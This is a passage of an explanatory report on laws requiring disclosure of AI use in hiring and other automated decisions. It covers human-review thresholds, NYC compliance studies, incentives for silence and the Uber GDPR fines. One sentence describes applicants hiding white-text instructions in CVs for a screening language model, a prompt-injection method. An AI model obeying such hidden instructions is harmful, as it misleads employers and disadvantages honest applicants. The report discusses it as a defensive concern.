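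The recruiter who took eight seconds may well have been trained and may have the authority to overrule the tool, but cannot have analysed much in that time. The recruiter who took three minutes meets every condition, so the rival company has no duties to Ruth under these rules. The score could still have affected her chances, because someone who sees a red rating before opening a CV may read the CV less generously. California's test does not take this into account.

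In principle, Colorado's test depends on whether an AI output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial, or "de minimis", factor and affects the outcome. The act leaves open how big a factor has to be, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two options in August. Under Standard 1, a factor would be de minimis only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under Standard 2, it could be de minimis if other information played a significantly larger role.

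Under either standard, the department proposed to presume that an AI output had influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker saw it or received information it had screened, and the outcome was consistent with it. An employer could rebut the presumption. Under Standard 1, it might show that the recruiter recorded a judgment before seeing the score, never saw the score, decided against it, or applied a documented rule such as a minimum grade. Under Standard 2, it could show that a recruiter with enough knowledge and authority had independently reviewed substantial other information, and that this information supported the outcome.

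The eight-second recruiter would fail both standards. The three-minute recruiter, who saw the score first, would struggle to meet Standard 1 but have a good case under Standard 2. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, likewise suggested that Standard 2 would make it easier for companies to argue that the act didn't apply to them. The department chose Standard 2 for its interim draft in October, and the attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November.

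According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters, the final rules keep a presumption that applies to a rank, score or similar output that the deployer reviewed "before or during the decision-making process". To rebut it, an employer needs evidence of the recruiter's power to overrule the tool, the time available for the review, and the other information the recruiter considered. The rival company might therefore avoid notifying Ruth, but only if it can prove what its recruiter did. If it kept no records, it would probably have to notify her, however carefully the recruiter read.

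New York City's law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human's conclusions. This test is workable when a formula sets the weights. If an AI score and an interview score each count for half, the AI score does not outweigh the other and the law does not apply. Colorado's August draft used almost exactly that arrangement as an example of a decision that requires a notice.

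The New York test is much harder to apply to a recruiter's thinking, since recruiters don't assign percentages to what they consider while skimming a CV. A recruiter who spends eight seconds on a CV probably gives the score more weight than anything else, but the employer itself decides whether that is the case.

Australia's test is whether the program's part in the process was "substantially and directly related" to the decision. Parliament's explanatory material suggests this means the program's part was a key factor in the human's decision. A score at the top of every file probably qualifies, even if the recruiter then reads the file for three minutes.

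The table assumes that each law otherwise applies to the company and to hiring.

| Place | What brings the decision within the rules | Eight seconds a file | Three minutes a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The decision is "based solely on automated processing"; token review does not count | Probably covered | Probably not, unless a court finds that the company "draws strongly" on the score |
| UK | There is "no meaningful human involvement" | Probably covered | Probably not |
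| California | The output replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Covered | Not covered |
| Colorado | The output "materially influences" the decision | Covered | Presumed covered, unless the company has evidence to rebut this |
| New York City | The tool "substantially assists or replaces" discretion | Probably covered | Probably not |
| Australia | A program does something "substantially and directly related" to the decision | Covered | Probably covered |

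### What would show that the review was real

Time is the easiest evidence to collect, because recruitment software can record when a recruiter opens a file and when they decide. But Ruth would need the time spent on her own file, because an average can mislead. An average of eight seconds a file could mean two minutes on each of 400 borderline applications and about three seconds on each of the other 9,600. That would be a sensible way to use 22 hours, but it would still leave most applicants with no real review.

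The rate of overruling is harder to interpret than it looks. If the recruiter never disagrees with the tool over thousands of files, something is probably wrong, but some agreement would occur even if the recruiter ignored the score. Suppose that the tool and the recruiter each put forward a share $s$ of the applicants, and that their choices are unrelated. The share of files on which they agree is then

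$$s^2 + (1-s)^2$$

If the recruiter and the scoring system each pick 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants, the share picked, $s$, is 0.1 and they would agree on 82% of files by chance. The recruiter's 98% agreement rate is well above that, which suggests that the score guided the decisions or that both responded to the same things in the CVs. But if each picks only 100 people, they would agree on 98% of files by chance, because both reject nearly everybody. An employer that interviews 1% of its applicants could therefore report a 98% confirmation rate even if the score had no influence.

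A more useful figure is how often the recruiter overturns one of the tool's rejections. If half of the 200 overrulings did this, the recruiter saved 100 people out of 9,000, or about 1.1%. That gives Ruth a rough idea of how likely the human stage was to help someone in her position.

Even this can't distinguish a recruiter who follows the tool from one who independently reaches the same view. An employer could find out by having recruiters judge a random sample of files with the scores hidden. If they agree with the tool on 85% of those files but on 98% when they can see the scores, the scores are changing decisions. This would show how the scores affect recruiters in general, but not whether Ruth's score changed the decision about her.

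The reviewer also needs other information. A recruiter who sees only a score and a name has nothing to check the score against. Adding a chatbot's summary of the CV helps little, since the recruiter is then checking one AI output against another. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) barred ADMT from assisting in the human review that people can request after an unfavourable decision. But Colorado doesn't count a tool used solely to summarise information as ADMT, so a reviewer could apparently still have relied on such a summary.

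Authority is the easiest of these to claim, because a job description can give a recruiter the power to overrule any score. A target of 450 files an hour, or eight seconds a file, takes most of that power away, and so does a manager who asks for a written justification only when the recruiter disagrees with the tool. For reviews on request, the same draft said that management must not steer the reviewer and that the employer must protect the reviewer from retaliation. It also preferred a reviewer who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had.

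The draft required the deployer to keep a record of each such review, including the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the timestamps, the evidence available, whether the reviewer overrode the output, and written reasons. In an October comment on Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, asked for records of what reviewers had actually considered. The same records would be just as useful for the original decision, where the employer's claim of human involvement determines whether the applicant is told about the AI.

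### The argument over scope

Business groups want tests that a human reviewer can satisfy. CCIA (2026), a computer industry trade association, complained in July that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's and asked for rules to raise it. CTA, which represents consumer technology companies, wanted Colorado to say that a tool does not materially influence a decision if a human with the power to override the output reviews it independently. NetChoice, an internet industry group, wanted the act to apply only where the decision-maker substantially and actually relied on the output.

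The department's move to Standard 2 met some of these requests but did not end the dispute. At the 26 October hearing, technology, banking and other industry groups raised concerns about possible conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

The most detailed criticism of the interim draft came from the US Chamber of Commerce in Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The Chamber welcomed Standard 2 but objected to the presumption that an output influenced any decision consistent with it. It argued that the presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer reached the tool's conclusion for independent reasons, which "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it" and would give employers less reason to pay for human review.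 The Chamber also wanted to exclude simple "if-then" cutoffs, objected that the department had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the obligations.

The Chamber is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, as the chance figures above show. But a presumption only decides who has to produce the evidence, and the employer has the timestamps and files, while Ruth has only an email. An employer that pays for 500 hours of careful review can afford to have its software log them. The complaint about incentives also seems overstated, because a notice is not a punishment, and a company that reviews applications properly might be glad to tell people that it does.

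The objection about trivial tools is stronger in some cases than in others. Besides tools that only organise information, Colorado's act already excludes routine scheduling and spreadsheets that need manual analysis and don't use machine learning. A rule that rejects everyone without a required licence involves no judgment, so there is a reasonable case for excluding it too. But "reject everyone who scores below 60" is also an if-then rule, and if a machine-learning model produced the score, excluding the rule would exclude the kind of system the act is mainly about.

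Consumer groups worry more about companies that stage a human review. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which campaigns on children's media, argued in *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) that a final human "rubber stamp" should not exempt a decision. In October, EPIC called the interim draft a positive step, but its counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of the draft rules "will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility".

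An early draft of California's regulations covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision, meaning that the output was a key factor in it. EPIC and CFA's *Comments to the CPPA on Proposed Regulations Regarding Cybersecurity, Risk Assessments* (2025) objected to "substantially" because it gave companies a reason to classify as many uses as possible as insubstantial. The groups also pointed to research suggesting that people trust automated outputs too much, so an output is likely to be a key factor whatever the company calls it. California's final test is even narrower, because it leaves out tools that merely facilitate a decision.

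The prediction about incentives is plausible. Suppose a recruiter costs £25 an hour. Properly reviewing the 10,000 files would cost £12,500, while spending eight seconds on each would cost about £560. Under a test like California's, a company that would rather not tell applicants about its tool could save almost £12,000 by doing the eight-second review and claiming it was a proper one, and applicants could not tell the difference.

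Colorado's presumption makes this harder, because the description has to hold up if someone asks for evidence. But it doesn't make the notice much more informative. One model notice in the August draft told an employee that an automated system was used in a promotion decision and that two people had reviewed the decision. The wording could have been the same if each reviewer had spent only eight seconds on the review.

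## Do deployers obey the disclosure rules, and what do they gain by silence?

Researchers have measured compliance with New York City's hiring law more carefully than with any other rule described so far. Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses a covered tool to notify candidates and to have an independent auditor check each year how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and races. The employer must also post a summary of the audit results on its website, so an outsider can look for both the notice and the summary.

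### Thirteen notices from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for both documents at 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect. The employers came mainly from a list of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. Acting as conscientious job seekers, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searched its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, and saved anything that might count. The researchers then discarded the false leads and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

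The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer emailed to applicants, which the law allows. But when they failed to find a notice, they had clicked through about 17 pages on average, which few applicants would do.

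Wright and colleagues could count the employers that visibly complied but not the ones that broke the law, because in practice each employer decides whether its own tool is covered. An employer with nothing on its website may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that it doesn't apply, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have completed the audit and kept the result private, sent its notices by email, or posted everything somewhere hard to find. The researchers call this uncertain status "null compliance". Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

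A rough calculation shows that Ruth could learn little from a missing notice. Suppose that 134 of the 267 employers, about half, used a covered tool, and that all 12 notices came from them. Then 122 of the 255 employers without a notice also used a tool. Finding no notice would lower Ruth's estimate of the chance that her employer used one only from 50% to 48%. If 120 of the 134 had posted notices, finding none would have lowered it to about 10%.

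Some of what employers did post was confusing. Several documents that students saved as notices were assurances that the company did not use such tools, or did not rely on them alone, though not relying on them alone is not enough to exempt a company from the law. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool. Only three notices mentioned the types of data the tool used.

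Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, continued searching until November 2024 and found 116 bias audits in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. The real gap is smaller, because not all such software scores or ranks people and some of the companies may not hire in New York. But the city keeps no public register of audits, and the search took hundreds of hours. Some employers and auditors also erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

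### What the city found when it looked

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, has mostly waited for complaints. But applicants who never receive the required notice have no reason to think anything is missing, so they are unlikely to complain. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department received very few complaints in the law's first two years. A company blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, puts the number at two.

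Some people may have tried to complain and failed. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of them never reached DCWP, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The consultants Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

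The Comptroller's office also rechecked 32 companies that DCWP had reviewed. DCWP had identified one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems. These involved the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results.

The 32 companies all came from published lists of employers that had posted bias audits, so they had already made some effort to obey. For employers that had posted nothing, the Comptroller's staff could only look for leads, such as federal discrimination cases that mentioned a hiring tool. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was unlikely to see any because hardly anyone complained and it had reviewed only companies that had published something.

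The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, and more help from the city's technology office in judging which tools the law covers. It declined to research why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors listed.

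Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner early in 2026, and the mayor has given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools, though law firms have an interest in telling clients that a crackdown is coming. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees. The city's hiring law also binds its own agencies, but the city would struggle to show that they follow it. In August the Comptroller told City & State (2026) that the city still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use.

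There is less compliance to measure in other places. By June, Illinois had postponed its rules on how and when employers must give their notices, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. From October 2027, Connecticut will require a notice that names the product, the data it analyses and the sources of that data, but only where the tool's output is a substantial factor in the decision. Employers will again be the first to judge whether it is, and many employers in the UK regulator's recruitment study probably misjudged a similar question.

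### Duties and lawsuits

An employer that posts the New York notice effectively admits that the law covers its tool, so it must also have the tool audited every year. An employer that decides the law doesn't cover its tool avoids both requirements. In the UK, a company that tells applicants nobody read the low-scoring applications practically admits that it makes solely automated decisions, so it must offer human intervention to applicants who ask for it.

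The work of reviewing rejections is easy to exaggerate. If one in ten of 9,900 rejected applicants asked for a review, and each review took three minutes, the reviews would take a recruiter about 50 hours. Companies probably worry more about the evidence that disclosure gives other people.

A New York audit reports an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group selected at the highest rate. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, although this is a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 without breaking that law, but people who want to sue the employer can then use the published figure as a starting point.

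Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it, and one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. This pattern is consistent with employers publishing only flattering results, though firms with better tools may simply be more willing to be audited.

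The sums at stake in discrimination cases also give employers a reason to stay silent. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. An employer's lawyer might reasonably think that risking a city fine is safer than publishing a number that could lead to a similar case.

Some employers avoided both risks by giving up the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One firm that replied to Wright and colleagues still used them elsewhere but not for New York jobs. A missing notice therefore sometimes means that an employer dropped the tools because of the law, but an applicant can't tell that case from the others either.

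### What admitting AI use does to trust

Deployers who disclose AI use can also lose some goodwill. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In case after case, people who said they had used AI were trusted less. The effect was slightly smaller among participants with a favourable view of technology. AZ Big Media's *Researchers discover disclosing AI usage can backfire* reports that, in these experiments, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

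The journal version, *The transparency dilemma*, found the penalty whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. If that holds in the real world, a law that makes everyone disclose won't remove the penalty for those who do so honestly.

A later paper by the same researchers, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, replicates the result. They argue that people see AI-assisted work as less typical of how such work is done, less committed and less authentic. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* provides independent support from 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. People rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped to write it. But people may care about authenticity in a short story for reasons that do not apply to a credit decision.

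Other results are more mixed. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews several studies that found similar penalties in news, and one in advertising that found both positive and negative effects. *LLM or Human?* (2026) asked machine-learning experts to judge research summaries, and disclosure raised both trust and quality ratings. Many of those experts already favoured disclosure, so they may have read it as a sign of integrity. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with news readers, only detailed disclosures lowered trust and a one-line label did little harm, although readers said they preferred detail or the option of seeing it. A deployer that wants to obey the law and keep its reputation therefore has a reason to give the least detailed notice the law permits.

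The grading experiment is the most relevant of these to affected people, since a grade is a decision about the student. The penalty probably matters less to a large employer than to a professor or a designer, who depends on the trust of a few people. A company with 10,000 applicants for 100 places could put off a thousand of them and still fill every place.

Silence also carries a risk. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the AI use. If admitting it costs $d$ in trust, exposure costs a larger amount $e$, and the chance of exposure is $q$, silence preserves more trust on average when

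$$qe < d$$

If we assume, for illustration, that exposure brings a 32-point loss, compared with the 16-point loss for admitting AI use, staying silent has the lower expected loss as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. That chance is probably far lower for a company that sends every rejected applicant the same email.

### Would applicants cheat?

Deployers often argue that people who knew how a system worked would game it. New York City officials have given this reason, along with trade secrecy, for withholding details of the algorithm that assigns children to schools. Cofone and Strandburg define gaming narrowly, as manipulation that makes people look more eligible than they are. They argue that disclosure can seriously increase gaming only if four conditions hold. The system must score people by imperfect stand-ins for what it is meant to measure. The disclosure must concern something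 that people can change, and changing it must be worth the effort or expense. The change must also improve the score without making the person any more suitable.

Suppose the tool that ranked Ruth counts how often a CV mentions teamwork. Publishing that would meet all four conditions, because she could add the word six times in a minute without getting any better at working with colleagues. Publishing that the tool looks for a forklift licence would normally fail the last condition, because an honest applicant could benefit only by getting one. If Ruth learned after her rejection that software had ranked her 4,000th, she still wouldn't know what to change.

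A notice that a language model will read the CVs is a harder case, because an applicant could hide an instruction to the model in white text on a white page for free. But anyone who already suspects AI can do this without a notice, and the employer can strip out hidden text before the model reads the file. Gaming is therefore a fair reason to withhold some of a tool's weights, but it doesn't justify hiding that the tool exists. Secrecy is easier to justify in fraud detection, because the people who would use the information are sometimes criminals. Cofone and Strandburg point out that even then, a deployer could disclose the sensitive parts to an auditor or oversight body.

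### Is it a trade secret?

Trade secrecy is supposed to encourage innovation by stopping competitors from copying an idea before its inventor has earned back the investment. Ordinarily, competitors can catch up by taking the product apart or by inventing something similar. Cofone and Strandburg argue that neither works well for decision-making systems, because the outputs are scattered among thousands of people and often only the deployer can evaluate them together. Secrecy can therefore last unusually long, and the investment it protects may be modest, since the deployer may have collected the necessary data cheaply through its ordinary business. If a public agency designs its own system, the innovation argument does not apply, because the public has already paid for the system.

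These arguments concern how a system works. There is even less reason to keep secret the fact that an employer uses a ranking tool, because a rival would gain almost nothing by learning it and vendors often advertise it in customer case studies.

Cofone and Strandburg argue more broadly that deployers should not judge these excuses themselves. They say a deployer that makes decisions about people is to some degree an agent of the public, much as a manager is an agent of shareholders, and that an agent with private information may use secrecy to hide bias, waste or shoddy work. This is easy to accept for a benefits office, but a private company filling 100 places would say that it works for its owners. Even so, few companies could deny that their interests differ from the public's and that they hold the evidence, and the argument needs only those two points.

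Under their proposal, a deployer would report how often its system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people, and how outcomes vary between groups. These figures reveal neither the system's design nor anything an applicant could exploit. If the errors ran strongly in one direction, or outcomes differed sharply between groups, the law would presume that the deployer had to disclose more unless it could justify the pattern.

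This would be difficult to apply to hiring. The company learns how the 100 people it hired turned out, but not how the 9,900 it rejected would have done, so it can't count its wrongful rejections. It can report outcomes by group, but New York already asks for that, and employers there decide for themselves whether they have to report. The trigger would probably work only if every large employer had to report outcomes, with or without AI. Filing the first report would then reveal nothing about an employer's software, so employers would have less reason to avoid it.

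### The company may not know, and the staff may not say

Some deployers are silent because they don't know what their vendors have sold them. Local Law 144 puts its duties on the employer, although most employers lease their tools from vendors, many of them outside the city's jurisdiction. An employer that pressed its vendor for answers would have more to disclose. Wright and colleagues point to research on "deliberate ignorance", in which organisations avoid finding out things that might create legal risk. An HR department that never asks whether its recruitment software uses machine learning can truthfully say it knows of no covered tool.

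Individual employees have their own reasons to hide their AI use. Schilke and Reimann cite a global survey of 13,000 people in which about half had used AI at work. A recruiter who admits that a chatbot drafted an assessment risks looking lazy, and also admits misconduct if the employer has banned chatbots. An employer with a strict ban may therefore know less about its employees' AI use than one with a permissive policy.

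Academic publishing shows this most clearly. Outside reviewers help journals decide whether to publish an author's work, and many journals forbid them to use AI. As *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) points out, reviewers who used it cannot say so without admitting that they broke the rule, and those who did not cannot prove it. An author who asks the editor whether AI shaped a review will therefore get the same answer either way.

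Where the rules allow people to disclose AI use, they can comply without revealing much. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) describes scholars who treat early help from a chatbot as scaffolding that they have since replaced, or who choose phrases with no agreed meaning, such as "minimal editorial support". The paper argues that the pressure to understate AI use is greatest for the most important work, but this is reasoning, not a finding. Participants in the design sessions reported in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) described disclosure as an "honour" system because nobody verifies what people say.

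Fear of personal blame may also discourage disclosure. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) models disclosure as a choice that can harm an author's reputation. A single author who acknowledges AI use is obviously the person who used it, while a team's statement doesn't identify who did, so the model predicts that larger teams will disclose more readily. In the raw data, single-author papers had the highest disclosure rate, but most of the information came from about four sources, which is too few to test the prediction. If the model is right about blame, staff will more readily accept a general statement that their company uses AI than a record of who pasted which CV into which chatbot, though the record would be far more useful to Ruth.

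### Why honest employers don't expose the silent ones

Economists have a well-known argument that disclosure should not need a law. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, firms will reveal what they know because customers assume the worst of firms that stay silent.

Suppose applicants care only about the share of applications that a human reads, and that at five employers the shares are 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. If no employer publishes its figure, applicants assume that each one reads the average, 60%. The employers at 100% and 80% can improve their reputations by publishing, so they do. The three silent employers now average 40%, which gives the one at 60% a reason to publish. The remaining two average 30%, so the employer at 40% publishes next. Applicants can then work out the last employer's figure from its silence.

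The argument depends on employers being unable to lie, but applicants cannot check what share of files a human read, so an employer that reads 20% can say it reads everything. Once every employer says so, applicants learn nothing from the claim, and an employer that does read everything cannot distinguish itself. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* makes a related argument about scholarship, drawing on the economist George Akerlof's work on markets in which buyers can't judge quality, and concludes that voluntary disclosure there will not settle on a workable standard. The assurances that the Cornell students found, in which companies said they did not use hiring tools, may well have been true, but applicants had no way to tell.

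The other conditions may not hold either. Disclosure has to be cheap, but it may bring a lawsuit. Applicants have to know that the employer has the information, but some employers don't know whether their software uses AI. Applicants also have to compare employers and draw the right conclusion from silence, which is hard for somebody applying for 50 jobs.

Silence arouses suspicion, as the theory predicts. In *LLM or Human?*, participants who were unsure who had written a summary paid less attention to its scientific merit and looked for robotic phrasing instead. Many job seekers similarly blame quick rejections on a machine. But this suspicion falls on every silent employer, including those whose recruiters read every application, so it gives employers little reason to disclose that they use AI.

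### What silence costs

That leaves the threat of a penalty. A company that thinks only about money will stay silent if the chance of being caught, $p$, multiplied by the penalty, $F$, is less than the cost of complying, $C$:

$$pF < C$$

Local Law 144 sets penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a company caught after 30 days at the top rate would owe $45,000. The city found one problem where the state's auditors found at least 17, so suppose the chance of being caught is 1 in 17. The expected penalty is then about $2,650. If the audit and legal advice needed to comply cost $20,000, an invented figure, staying silent would save the company more than $17,000.

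The result depends on how long the violation lasts and how the city counts violations. Wright and colleagues thought the text did not make clear whether to count them by system, applicant or job posting. In the table, the 1-in-17 chance and the $20,000 cost stay the same and only the penalty changes.

| How the city counts | Penalty | Expected loss from silence | Chance of being caught at which complying becomes cheaper |
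|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days at $1,500 | $45,000 | about $2,650 | 44% |
| One year at $500 a day | $182,500 | about $10,700 | 11% |
| One year at $1,500 a day | $547,500 | about $32,200 | 3.7% |
| $500 for each of 10,000 applicants who got no notice | $5 million | about $294,000 | 0.4% |

If the city counted violations by applicant, even a very small chance of a penalty would make the law worth obeying. A company's lawyer would probably give that possibility little weight, since a regulator that found one problem among 32 companies seems unlikely to seek $5 million from one of them.

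The 1-in-17 chance of being caught is probably also too high, because it comes from companies that had already published audits. An employer that published nothing would have been harder to catch. If a silent employer's chance were 1 in 200, the expected loss from a full year at the top rate would be about $2,740, almost the same as in the original calculation. Complying can cost more than the audit itself. If publishing the results created a 2% chance of a $365,000 settlement like iTutorGroup's, that would add an expected $7,300 to the $20,000 audit cost.

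Not every employer reasons this way. Some posted notices or dropped their tools even though they faced almost no risk of a fine, perhaps because they dislike breaking the law or because their lawyers are cautious. For the others, compliance would be cheaper if the city caught about one silent employer in 27 and fined each a year's penalties at the top rate. In its reply to the Comptroller, before Levine took charge, DCWP declined to set up a process to look for silent employers.

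## Can people find out by asking, complaining or suing?

A person who gets no notice, or only a vague one, can still try to find out. Ruth could write to the company that rejected her, complain to a regulator if the reply doesn't help, and go to court if the regulator does nothing. She could also check whether a public register or newspaper has already published the information.

### Asking the company

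In the EU and the UK, a request for access to personal data is normally free and can be made by email without a lawyer. Ruth should ask under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR whether software alone made the decision. She should also ask for a copy of her data, including any score or rank, in case the company replies that its recruiter decided.

She could also ask when anybody looked at her file. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank (C-579/21), the EU's Court of Justice held that people can learn on what dates and why staff consulted their data, though not normally which employees did. If the software rated Ruth red at 02:14:07 and rejected her a second later, before anybody had opened her file, the company would find it hard to claim that a human had decided.

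If the company admits to a solely automated decision, it has to explain it. The leading case on how well it must do so is C-203/22, at the EU's Court of Justice. An Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a bad risk. She asked the agency to explain. The Austrian data protection authority and a federal court both took her side, but Vienna's city administration, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the agency had already told her enough. She went back to court, and the judges referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

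The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure actually applied to her data. Neither a bare formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would do, since hardly anyone could follow them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the outcome. Ruth's employer might write that two more years of site experience would have moved her from 4,000th place to about 900th. She would then know that software ranked her and what counted against her, and the employer would not have revealed any of the model's weights.

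The agency had also relied on trade secrecy. Under the ruling, a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must put the claim before the competent authority or court, as Rijo explains, and cannot simply refuse to answer. The authority or court sees the information and weighs the company's interest against the person's. An Austrian court applied the ruling that May and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. Such a review is better for the person than a letter that says only "trade secret", but it happens only if they take the refusal further.

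California's broader access right has not yet taken effect, so nobody knows how businesses will respond to requests. The rules let a business leave trade secrets out of its answer without first having to show them to a regulator.

Rijo writes that most people who discover an automated decision do so through an access request. That may well be true, but many requests fail, some for ordinary reasons. Employers commonly delete rejected applicants' files after some months, and some AI use leaves no record.

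Others look more like obstruction, or at least indifference. More than 170 French drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber complained about how hard it was to exercise their rights. CNIL's *UBER* (2024), from the French data protection authority, describes what its Dutch counterpart found. Uber had not supplied the data in an accessible format, had given drivers information about its processing in English, and had made the request form too hard to reach in the app. The data included log-ins, disconnections, routes and comments from customers and Uber, according to LDH's *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024), a statement from the French human rights league that represented the drivers. A driver might therefore have received evidence of an automatic decision without being able to recognise it.

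People can also ask a court to enforce an access request, and the result can depend on how closely the judges examine the company's claims. Drivers from Britain and Portugal, whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud, sued it in Amsterdam for an explanation. In 2021 the district court accepted that Uber's staff had reviewed the cases and ruled against the drivers. In April 2023 the appeal court found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to explain the decisions. An applicant who gets a letter mentioning "human review" would have to go to court to have that claim tested in the same way.

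### Complaining to a regulator

Complaining to a regulator is free, and the regulator can demand documents and question staff. The French drivers' complaint eventually led to what was then the second-largest GDPR fine, after one against Meta.

The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. It closed accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. A driver without an account earns nothing from the app. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that grounds for suspicion included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them.

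PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps people retrieve their data from apps, helped the drivers seek theirs. In its press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), the association says its research found that drivers were deactivated automatically, with no warning and no chance to appeal. The human rights league, LDH, took the drivers' complaint to CNIL, the French data protection authority. CNIL passed the file to the Dutch authority because the GDPR gives the lead in such cases to the country where the company has its main European base, which for Uber is the Netherlands.

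PersonalData.IO dates the complaint to 2019, but CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that it arrived in 2020, with additions in 2021. The Dutch investigation began in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The period of automatic deactivations in the case begins |
| 2020 | CNIL receives the complaint on behalf of 171 drivers |
| April 2021 | The Dutch authority starts investigating |
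| 2022 | The period of deactivations in the case ends |
| December 2023 | €10 million fine for poor handling of access requests and incomplete information |
| July 2024 | €290 million fine for sending drivers' data to the US without adequate safeguards |
| August 2026 | €824,990,000 fine for solely automated decisions and insufficient information about them |
| October 2026 | Uber's appeal against the latest fine is pending |

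About six years after the complaint, and more than five after the investigation began, an authority announced that no human had taken part in these decisions. A driver Uber blocked in 2018 could have waited eight years. The board says Uber has stopped the practice, so the finding came too late to restore anybody's income. The drivers will not receive the fine either, although PersonalData.IO's founder, Paul-Olivier Dehaye, told Sterling that the group was preparing a class action for compensation.

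After the first fine, LDH said in February 2024 that the drivers should finally get access to the data, but only once Uber's appeal had been heard. The drivers wanted the data for separate cases asking French labour tribunals to recognise them as employees.

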